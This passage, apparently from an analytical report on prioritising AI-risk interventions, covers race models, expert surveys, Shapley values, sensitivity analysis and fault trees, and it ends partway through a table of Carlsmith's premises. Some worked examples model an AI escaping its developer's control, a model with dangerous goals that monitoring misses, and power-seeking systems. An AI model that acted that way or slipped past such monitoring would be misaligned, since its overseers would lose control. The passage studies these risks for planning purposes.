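In their model, catastrophes arrive at random and each permanently lowers consumption. Let $w_i$ be the share of its consumption that society would give up forever to avert catastrophe $i$ alone, and let $\tau_i$ be the share that averting it would actually cost. An ordinary test approves the project if $w_i$ exceeds $\tau_i$. Martin and Pindyck convert both shares into units of well-being, using a number $\eta$, greater than 1, for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

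$$B_i = (1-w_i)^{1-\eta} - 1 \qquad\qquad K_i = (1-\tau_i)^{1-\eta} - 1$$

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes to avert that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{1 + \sum B_i}{\prod (1+K_i)}$$

In these units the benefits add up while the costs multiply, so funding every project that passes the test on its own can be a mistake. Suppose that $\eta$ is 2 and society faces five identical catastrophes. It would pay 20% of its consumption to avert any one of them alone, and each costs 15% to avert.

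| Catastrophes averted | Net gain, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 8.4% |
| 3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 4.4% |
| 5 | −0.2% |

All five projects pass the ordinary test, but society should carry out only two, and carrying out all five would be slightly worse than doing nothing. Once it has averted one catastrophe, society would pay 16.7% to avert another, which is still more than the cost. After averting two, it would pay only 14.3% to avert a third, which is less than the cost.

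Projects of this kind are substitutes, whereas measures against separate extinction risks are complements. A society that expects fewer disasters expects to be richer, and a richer society loses less well-being from any given percentage cut in consumption. Removing one extinction risk, however, leaves more future to lose to the others. A list of AI risks may include both a long economic disruption and a loss of control that kills everyone, so a planner can't assume that all the interventions against them affect one another's value in the same way.

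### Choosing a set

When a measure's value depends on which others are in force, a planner has to choose a whole set of measures. There are about 8.4 million ways to choose ten measures from 27 candidates. Greedy selection is a shortcut that works like Chiu and colleagues' stepwise ranking of HIV programmes. The planner keeps adding the measure with the largest effect, given those already chosen, until there are ten.

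George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the greedy set achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible set would achieve, provided that returns diminish across the set. Let $f(S)$ be the risk that a set $S$ removes. The condition is that

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)$$

whenever $T$ contains everything in $S$ and perhaps more. A measure must never remove more risk when it joins a larger set than when it joins a smaller one. The proof also requires that no measure ever increases the risk, that an empty set removes none, and that the planner chooses a fixed number $k$ of measures, which amounts to saying that they all cost the same.

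Suppose the best set of $k$ measures removes $V$ points and the planner's set so far removes less. Adding the whole best set to the planner's set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, adding each of those measures separately would produce gains that sum to at least the gain from adding them all together. So one of them must close at least $1/k$ of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does no worse. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k V$, which is always less than $V/e$.

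Greedy selection can still miss the best set. Suppose measure A blocks routes to catastrophe that carry 6 points of risk, while B and C each block 5 points. B and C don't overlap, but A also blocks 3 of the 5 points that each of them blocks. A greedy planner choosing two measures would start with A and then gain only 2 more points from B or C, for a total of 8, whereas B and C together would remove 10.

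Differences in cost weaken the guarantee. Suppose a planner with $10 million can spend $1 million on a measure that removes 0.2 points or $10 million on one that removes 1 point. The cheaper measure removes twice as much per dollar, so a planner who ranks by that ratio buys it and can no longer afford the other. A simple precaution is to compare the finished list with the best single measure the budget could buy.

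When interventions are strong complements, choosing them one at a time isn't guaranteed to get close to the best combination. Suppose tests for dangerous capabilities remove no risk on their own, because nobody can act on the results, and the power to block a release removes none either, because nobody knows which models to block. Together they remove 10 points of risk. A filter removes 3 points whatever else is chosen. A planner who can choose two measures, and picks whichever adds most at each step, starts with the filter and then finds that neither of the others adds anything. The planner ends with 3 points instead of 10, and would still end with 3 if the pair removed 50.

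The planner can avoid this by listing the tests and the blocking power as a single package that takes up both places. That requires knowing which measures belong together. Checking every pair among 27 measures would take 351 comparisons, and some packages may need three measures.

Measures that each reduce a different, independent extinction risk are easier to rank, even though they are complements. Each one multiplies the chance of survival by a fixed factor, whatever else is in place. When costs are equal, the best set therefore consists of the measures with the largest factors, and greedy selection finds it.

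### Dividing the credit

Once a set of measures is in place, people may want to know how much of the success belongs to each. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed a way to divide the value of a joint effort in 1953. It imagines adding the measures one at a time, records what each adds when its turn comes, and averages over every possible order. For $n$ measures, the Shapley value of measure $i$ is

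$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the measures in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley values add up to the effect of the full set.

Tests, blocking power and the filter can be introduced in six orders. The tests add 10 points in the three orders where they come after the blocking power and nothing in the other three, so their Shapley value is 5. Blocking power also gets 5 and the filter gets 3, for a total of 13.

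These are reasonable shares of the credit, but a funder can't tell from them what to fund next. If none of the measures exists and a funder can pay for only one, it should choose the filter, even though the filter has the lowest Shapley value. The tests will remove 10 points, twice their Shapley value, if a law already gives the regulator blocking power, but none if no such law ever passes.

Shapley values can also mislead a funder when measures are substitutes. Three identical layers that each halve the remaining risk cut it from 80% to 10%, and each has a Shapley value of 23.3 percentage points, a third of the 70-point reduction. A fourth identical layer would remove only 5 points, because it would halve the 10% that is left. The Shapley value is higher because it averages over all the orders in which the layers could be added, including those in which a layer comes first and halves the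 full 80%. Importance measures for fault trees start from the system as it stands, so they come closer to measuring what the funder needs to know.

### Two surveys of experts

Expert surveys could in principle show which AI measures overlap and which depend on each other. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated, on a five-point agreement scale, whether each measure would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support overall, with 70% to 91% of the experts agreeing, depending on the risk.

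These percentages count experts, not the amount of risk a measure removes. A measure that nearly all of them expect to help a little can outrank one that most expect to help enormously. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required every measure, that developers carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. The experts therefore rated each measure with one of the most important complements already in place. An incident report may do little good where no regulator can act on it, and several participants warned that the measures depended heavily on such conditions.

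The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and some measures ranked differently than in their separate ratings. A ban on using AI for high-stakes applications ranked between 19th and 24th in the separate ratings for the four risks but sixth in the combinations. Deeper access to models for approved outside researchers ranked between first and sixth in the ratings but 14th in the combinations. Outside audits were the most popular choice, and almost two-thirds of the experts included them. Deeper access for researchers may add less once auditors are already examining the models.

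The data can't establish this, although it would be a sensible case of substitution. The two questions differ in more than the presence of other measures, since respondents stated their agreement about a single risk in one and made a choice across all risks in the other. Uuk and colleagues say the changes may only reflect inconsistent answers to a complicated survey.

Counting how many experts chose each measure doesn't identify a good set either. If five experts each pick two measures, two might pick A and B, two C and D, and one A and C. A and C would then get the most votes, with three each, although four of the five experts preferred a different pair. If A works only with B, and C only with D, choosing A and C would achieve nothing.

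In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

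The experts then estimated the risk in the same scenario with two safeguards in force. The first required companies to keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Under the second, major economies required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

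The headline figures give only this joint effect, which very different combinations of individual effects could produce. The next table shows three invented examples, all starting from 1.25%.

| How the safeguards might interact | Risk with model safeguards only | Risk with screening only | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent layers | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.4% |
| Either one is enough | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
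| Neither works without the other | 1.25% | 1.25% | 0.4% |

If the safeguards are independent layers, the one adopted first removes 0.54 points and the other removes 0.31. If either is enough on its own, a government should adopt the cheaper one and spend the rest of the money elsewhere. If they work only together, it should adopt both or neither.

An attacker who needs both instructions from a model and genetic material from a supplier faces two barriers. This suggests that model safeguards and supplier safeguards are substitutes, because either could stop the attacker. Within the model safeguards, however, jailbreak protection and keeping the model proprietary look like complements. Each achieves little without the other, because an attacker could download an open model and remove its protection, or jailbreak a proprietary model that lacks protection. Each measure might therefore seem weak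 when rated alone.

The value of both safeguards also depends on how much AI helps. They remove 0.85 points in the scenario, but if AI gives no help, the total risk is only 0.3%. A later randomised trial tested how much access to AI models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the trial's results. They also predicted that if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement, the risk would be twice as high.

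To separate two safeguards' individual effects from their joint effect, a study would ask each forecaster four questions: what the risk would be with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both. Covering every measure and every pair among the 27 measures that Uuk and colleagues studied would take 379 questions for a single risk, so a survey would have to start with the pairs most likely to interact, such as audits and researcher access.

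## Measures that help in one regime and harm in another

Conditions can reverse a measure's effect as well as change its size. Suppose that slowing one cautious developer lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points if its rivals slow down too, but raises it by 10 points if a less careful rival takes the lead. A planner who thinks there is a 70% chance that the rivals will follow expects an average reduction of 1.2 points. The measure therefore looks mildly useful, although its effect is large in either case. The average also doesn't show that the developer could do better by slowing down only after its rivals had committed to do the same, which would give an expected reduction of 4.2 points.

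Most of the research on such reversals uses game theory and treats AI development as a race in which developers trade safety for speed. These models are based on very little data, but they can show which condition reverses an effect.

### Information about rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to the others, where $e$ measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When $e$ is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is small, capability hardly matters, and a team can overtake almost any rival by neglecting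 safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors worked out how much safety the teams choose in equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice. The next table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with $e = 0.5$.

| Importance of skill, $\mu$ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
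| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't even know their own strength. If they already know it, publishing everyone's capabilities lowers the risk when $\mu$ is small and raises it when $\mu$ is large. For $\mu$ above 1.5, the two risks are

$$\text{own only: } \frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2} \qquad\qquad \text{everyone's: } \frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{e^2}{3\mu^2}$$

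and they are equal at $\mu \approx 1.67$. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which rarely happens when $\mu$ is large. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, and that happens more often.

Adding competitors can also raise or lower risk. When teams know only their own capability and $\mu = 2$, the risk is 44% with five teams and 19% with two. At $\mu = 4$, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability.

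In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two countries have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when $m$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $m$ is 10. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that public information is safer than private information unless $m$ is high. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut back on safety, and the second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead is decisive. They expect $m$ to be low when researchers are still searching widely for ideas that work, and high when a new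 technology is an iteration of an existing one.

One experiment casts some doubt on the benefit of publishing capabilities. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Their unsafe choices depended on their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind, as well as their taste for risk. If developers react the same way, telling a trailing team how far behind it is could make it more reckless. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies or governments, but this one tests an assumption behind the case for publication.

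### Safety rules and limits on computing power

The Anh Han and co-authors asked when regulating a race does good in *To regulate or not* (2019). A developer that skips safety precautions moves $s$ times as fast as one that takes them, but with probability $p$ a disaster wipes out its gains. Suppose the prize for finishing first is much larger than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers then reach the prize $s$ times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its half with probability $1-p$. Both would do better to be safe if

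$$s(1-p) < 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

Developers are still tempted to skip precautions above this limit, because an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize. If developers copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff in an evenly mixed population, safety spreads only when $p$ exceeds $1-1/(3s)$.

With $s = 1.5$, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, a rule that enforces safety makes developers better off, because without it they would choose the unsafe strategy and be collectively worse off. Above 78%, they choose safety without a rule. Below 33%, the rule makes them worse off because the harm from delaying AI's benefits outweighs the protection.

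That last result is about welfare, and the rule still prevents disasters. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, as a failed product might. If a disaster also hurt everyone else, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower values of $p$, and for extinction the minimum value would be close to zero. The case against regulation in the low-risk regime doesn't apply to the catastrophes that most concern AI safety researchers.

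*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety, and having more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

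Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so a cap on computing power could make AGI more dangerous. Above it, the cap makes AGI safer.

A planner also has to consider timing. Suppose a looser cap raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 40% to 60%, but lowers the chance that AGI, if built, causes a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The chance of a catastrophe within the ten years still rises, from 8% to 9%.

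### Safety measures that restart a race

In 2026 several leaders of American AI companies supported "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capabilities development so safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed $g$ below 1. If either firm passes the threshold, both face a hazard $\lambda$ of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Otherwise there is no danger. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

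With a constant hazard and a discount rate $r$, the value of each strategy to firms that start level at the threshold is

$$\text{both pace: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{both race: } \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is worth more and pacing can't last. If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between these limits, both racing and pacing are stable, because each firm paces if it expects the other to and races otherwise.

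With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the hazard beyond the threshold is 0.6 and the firms are pacing, so there is no risk of disaster. A new containment method then lowers the hazard to 0.4. Pacing is no longer stable, and if the firms race, the chance of a disaster within two units of time is 55%. If they had already been racing, the same method would have lowered that chance from 70% to 55%.

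Research that advances the safety threshold faster has the opposite strategic effect. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the limits to 0.3 and 0.6, so a hazard of 0.4 is again enough to sustain pacing. Two safety projects could look equally good to an engineer but affect the race in opposite ways, because one makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous and the other lets firms advance further without exceeding it.

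Transparency helps in this model because, between the two limits, pacing lasts only if firms quickly notice when a rival starts racing. Otherwise the rival builds up a lead before they respond. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish each other. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if developers can respond to each other over time.

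The results assume that firms know how large the hazard is. A firm that wrongly believes the hazard is small will race even when the true hazard is large enough to sustain pacing.

### The climb to Armageddon

Could safety work in general do harm? Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. It will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so giving it to her only makes the fall worse. Their argument about AI, which they call a climb to Armageddon, has four premises:

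- **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will happen, which for AI might mean an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
- **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
- **Comparison:** safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- **Common Decency:** people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

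It follows that people shouldn't do safety work. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

Certain Failure is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Suppose AI has a 20% hazard of failing each year, safety work halves this, and the harm from the first failure is proportional to the number of years before it. If the danger lasts forever, safety work delays the first failure from year 5 to year 10 on average and so doubles the expected harm. If the danger ends after five years, perhaps because developers learn to build reliable systems, safety work reduces the expected harm by almost a third, because it raises the chance that AI never fails. In this example, safety work reduces the expected harm if the danger ends within about 12.6 years.

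Cappelen and his colleagues use "optimists" for people who reject Certain Failure because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. They reply to the optimists that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect reliability is much harder to achieve than destruction. They add that even if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, random fluctuations would eventually make danger the stronger of the two. These are reasons to expect a failure eventually, but they don't show that the danger will last long enough for delay to be harmful.

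Others challenge Getting Worse by accepting that a failure will come and trying to limit the damage. The philosophers answer that these efforts face the same obstacles and may also postpone some failures until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures could be worthwhile, like handles fixed to a rock face that would help a climber climb and also soften her fall.

A third group, the holists, look beyond the first failure. Some think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Others say that if the catastrophe is inevitable, we should at least prevent the smaller disasters before it. Others hope that people will learn from a failure they survive. Cappelen and his co-authors treat all of these as challenges to Comparison, but learning from failure is instead a challenge to Getting Worse. Safety work may still delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, so Comparison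 may still hold. But if people survive that failure and learn from it, a worse first failure need not make the overall outcome worse.

For example, suppose that without safety work, the first failure kills 20,000 people, changes little and leaves a 10% risk of extinction. With safety work, the first failure comes later and kills 500,000 people, but it prompts governments to make reforms that cut the risk of extinction to 4%. The second outcome is much better, despite the worse first failure. But if the smaller failure would have led to the same reforms, delaying it would only increase the death toll. And if safety work delayed the first failure until nobody could survive it, no reforms could follow.

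Learning therefore refutes the general argument but doesn't prove that safety work helps. Its effect depends partly on how large a failure has to be before people change course. In the race Tan models in *The Suicide Region*, even serious warning disasters don't slow the competitors. The philosophers answer the hope of learning by arguing that their reasoning applies to each new climb, but this assumes that the climber learns nothing from earlier climbs.

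### Does racing to AGI reduce risk?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for a country to try to build AGI before its rivals. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it first would let a country dominate the others, that a rival's dominance would be a disaster, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that safety researchers need to study advanced models, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

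Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers can study each generation of models for only half as long before the next. They get the same models either way, so the need for advanced models doesn't justify the rush. Racing also leaves less time for treaties and legislation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

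Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would bring dominance. Dominance may require a long lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. The next table gives a country's payoffs as supporters of racing see them and as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them.

| The country's choice | Supporters: rival holds back | Supporters: rival races | Revised: rival holds back | Revised: rival races |
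|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

On the revised payoffs, racing is still at least as good as holding back whatever the rival does, so the case against racing depends on restraint making the rival less likely to race. If the rival will certainly race when the country does, then on the supporters' payoffs holding back is better only if it lowers the rival's chance of racing below one-third. On the revised payoffs, lowering it below two-thirds is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so these fractions are illustrative.

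They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If racing its rival would be worse for a country than losing, it should hold back even when the rival is certain to race.

Slowing down also has a cost, because it can leave people exposed to dangerous systems for longer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes the hazard of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. If capability grows steadily over $T$ months and every level is equally dangerous, the cumulative hazard is

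$$\left(h+\frac{k}{T}\right)\frac{1-e^{-\sigma T}}{\sigma}$$

where $h$ is the monthly hazard from use, $k$ is the total hazard from training, both before any safety learning, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which safety knowledge reduces them. Using the paper's value for $\sigma$, 0.086 per month, suppose that an 18-month period of rapid progress carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Stretching it to 36 months lowers the risk to 72% if half the original hazard comes from use, but raises it to 78% if four-fifths does.

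The paper's full model favours slowing down much more strongly. It places three-quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability range, so delay gives researchers more time to learn before the worst danger arrives. A rule that applies to all developers and stretches the period to 69 months lowers the risk from 75% to about 4%. A single developer that slows to the same pace achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

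### A test for proposals

Anyone who proposes a measure should name the variable that would reverse its effect, estimate the value at which the reversal would happen, and say what is known about the variable's current value. Here is how the test applies to five proposals.

| Proposal | What could reverse its effect | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish developers' capabilities | How decisive a small lead is, and whether rivals can respond in time | Developers can respond to each other, but nobody has measured how decisive a lead would be |
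| Cap each firm's computing power | Whether the number of firms is above the critical number | The leading firms are easy to count, but the critical number depends on disputed estimates of doom |
| Make it less dangerous to exceed the safety threshold | Whether fear of disaster is holding firms back | Company leaders have endorsed pacing, but this doesn't show that their firms have slowed down |
| Slow every developer | How much of the hazard comes from models already in use | Modellers assume a share, because there are no data on catastrophes |
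| Race to AGI | How much restraint would reduce a rival's chance of racing | In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no sign of a full race, but nobody has measured how rivals would respond |

A proposal can fail this test even if its average effect looks good. If one developer plans to slow down alone, for example, the result depends on whether its rivals follow. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. It therefore gives the developer little reason to expect its rivals to slow down. The developer could instead promise to slow down once named rivals accept the same limit and let outsiders check that they keep to it.

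## Sensitivity analysis of AI risk models

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output depends on each of its inputs. Planners need this information to find out what would reverse an intervention's effect. Modellers mostly use sensitivity analysis to decide which estimates to improve. It can also help people choose interventions, but an input may strongly influence the estimated risk without offering a way to reduce that risk.

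### Changing one input at a time

Local methods start from a single set of best guesses and make small changes to it. The basic measure is the derivative $\partial R/\partial x_i$, the change in the risk $R$ for each unit of change in the input $x_i$. The elasticity expresses the same relation in percentages:

$$E_i = \frac{x_i}{R}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}$$

With an elasticity of 2, a 1% cut in the input lowers the risk by about 2%. Analysts also vary each input in turn from a low value to a high one while holding the others at their best guesses. They often draw the results as a tornado diagram, a set of horizontal bars with the longest at the top.

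These methods work well when the model is nearly linear. But suppose $X_1$ is the chance that a dangerous AI system escapes its developer's control and $X_2$ is the chance that nobody then stops it, so the risk is $Y = X_1X_2$. The derivative with respect to each input equals the other input. At $(X_1, X_2) = (0.9, 0.1)$, the derivatives are 0.1 for $X_1$ and 0.9 for $X_2$, so a small change in $X_2$ has nine times the effect of the same change in $X_1$. At $(0.1, 0.9)$, a small change in $X_2$ has a ninth of the effect of the same change in $X_1$. Both elasticities are always 1, because reducing either input by 1% reduces the risk by 1%. An analyst could therefore report that $X_2$ is more important than $X_1$, less important, or equally important, depending on the best guesses for the inputs and the choice of measure.

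Changing one input at a time also misses effects that require changing two. For example, if two inputs start at 0, the risk might stay at 0 when either one is raised to 1 but rise to 1 when both are. Derivatives can miss thresholds in a similar way. If an inspection scheme starts to work at exactly $50 million of spending, the derivative of its effect at $40 million is zero.

The analyst also leaves most combinations of inputs untried. If every input is scaled from 0 to 1, with its best guess at 0.5, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square. Every point the analyst tries lies within the largest circle that fits in the square, which covers 79% of the square's area. With six inputs, the equivalent ball fills 8% of the space of combinations, and with ten it fills 0.25%.

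### Changing all the inputs

Global methods vary every input over its whole plausible range. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap one, now known as Morris screening. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes one input by a step $\Delta$, then changes the next from wherever the model now is, and continues until every input has moved once. Each step gives an elementary effect:

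$$d_i = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k)-f(x_1,\dots,x_k)}{\Delta}$$

The analyst repeats this from several starting points and calculates two numbers for each input. The average absolute size of the input's elementary effects, $\mu^*$, measures its overall influence. Their standard deviation, $\sigma$, measures how much the input's effect varies between starting points. In $Y = X_1X_2$, with points spread evenly between 0 and 1, both inputs have a $\mu^*$ of 0.5 and a $\sigma$ of about 0.29. If the model were $X_1 + X_2$, every elementary effect would be 1 and $\sigma$ would be zero. A large $\sigma$ indicates that an input's effect depends on the regime, but the cause could be a curve in that input's own effect or an interaction with another input.

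Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, can separate these. They divide the variance of the output among the inputs. When the inputs are independent, the first-order index and the total index of input $i$ are

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

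where $X_{\sim i}$ means every input except $X_i$. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the exact value of $X_i$. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if they learned everything else. The gap between them comes from interactions.

For $Y = X_1X_2$, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the average of $Y$ is 1/4 and the average of $Y^2$ is 1/9, so

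$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \frac{1}{9} - \frac{1}{16} = \frac{7}{144}$$

Once $X_1$ is known, the average of $Y$ is $X_1/2$, which has variance $1/48$, or $3/144$. The first-order index of $X_1$ is therefore 3/7, and by symmetry so is that of $X_2$. The remaining 1/7 is their interaction, which makes each total index 4/7. The total indices add to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

The two inputs therefore matter equally over the full range, even though their derivatives at $(0.9, 0.1)$ differ ninefold. But if $X_1$ could only lie between 0.8 and 1 and $X_2$ between 0 and 0.2, $X_2$ alone would explain 98% of the variance and $X_1$ about 1%. Sobol indices depend on the analyst's uncertainty about the inputs as well as on the model, so two analysts who use the same equations but different ranges can rank the inputs differently.

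An important input can also have a first-order index of zero. Suppose that slowing one developer reduces risk when rivals follow and increases it by the same amount when they don't. Let the change in risk be $-X_1X_2$, where $X_1$ runs from $-1$ (the developer speeds up) to 1 (it slows down) and $X_2$ runs from $-1$ (rivals do the opposite) to 1 (they follow). If the two inputs are independent and each averages zero, learning either value alone leaves the expected change at zero, so both first-order indices are zero. Both total indices are 1. Before dropping an input from a model, an analyst should check that its total index is small.

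Sobol indices need many more runs than Morris screening. For a model with six inputs, ten Morris paths take 70 runs, while a standard Sobol estimator with a base sample of 1,000 takes 8,000. A simple AI risk model can be run that many times in seconds. Getting defensible ranges for the inputs is much harder. If the inputs are correlated, the output variance no longer divides simply among the inputs and their interactions.

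### Importance measures from reactor safety

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors with fault trees have developed their own measures of how much each component matters. Let $R$ be the probability of the disaster at the top of the tree. Let $R_{i=1}$ be this probability if event $i$ is certain and $R_{i=0}$ be this probability if event $i$ is impossible.

- Birnbaum importance is $R_{i=1} - R_{i=0}$. This equals the derivative of the risk with respect to the event's probability.
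- Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves the event, which in a simple tree is $(R - R_{i=0})/R$.
- Risk achievement worth is $R_{i=1}/R$, the factor by which the risk would grow if the event were certain.
- Risk reduction worth is $R/R_{i=0}$, the factor by which the risk would fall if the event were impossible.

In a small invented tree, catastrophe happens if someone steals a certain model (1%), or if a model develops dangerous goals (10%) and monitoring misses them (50%). If the three events are independent, the total risk is 5.95%.

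| Measure | Theft | Dangerous goals | Monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Fussell–Vesely | 16% | 83% | 83% |
| Risk achievement worth | 16.8 | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.19 | 5.95 | 5.95 |

Theft ranks first on two measures and last on the other two. Its high risk achievement worth is a reason to maintain existing security, because the risk would rise almost 17-fold if security collapsed. But even perfect security would reduce the risk by only 0.95 percentage points, because theft is already unlikely. Halving the chance that monitoring fails would reduce it by about 2.5 points. The Fussell–Vesely figures total well over 100% because dangerous goals and failed monitoring contribute to the same catastrophes, so a planner can't treat the figures as separate shares of the risk.

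In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, specifically AI that becomes far more intelligent than humans by repeatedly improving itself. Its events include properties of the AI and the ways people research, develop and manage it. Barrett and Baum combined the tree with influence diagrams, which show where interventions would act, and offered the model as a foundation for quantitative work. The tree helps planners see which failures have to happen together, but ranking the events with the four measures would require estimates of their probabilities.

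### Carlsmith's six premises

The model that analysts have examined most is from a 2021 report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He set out six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. His estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Risk removed by lowering it one point | Total risk if it were certain |
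|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, planning AI becomes feasible | 65% | 0.08 points | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 0.06 points | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 0.13 points | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 0.08 points | 7.9% |
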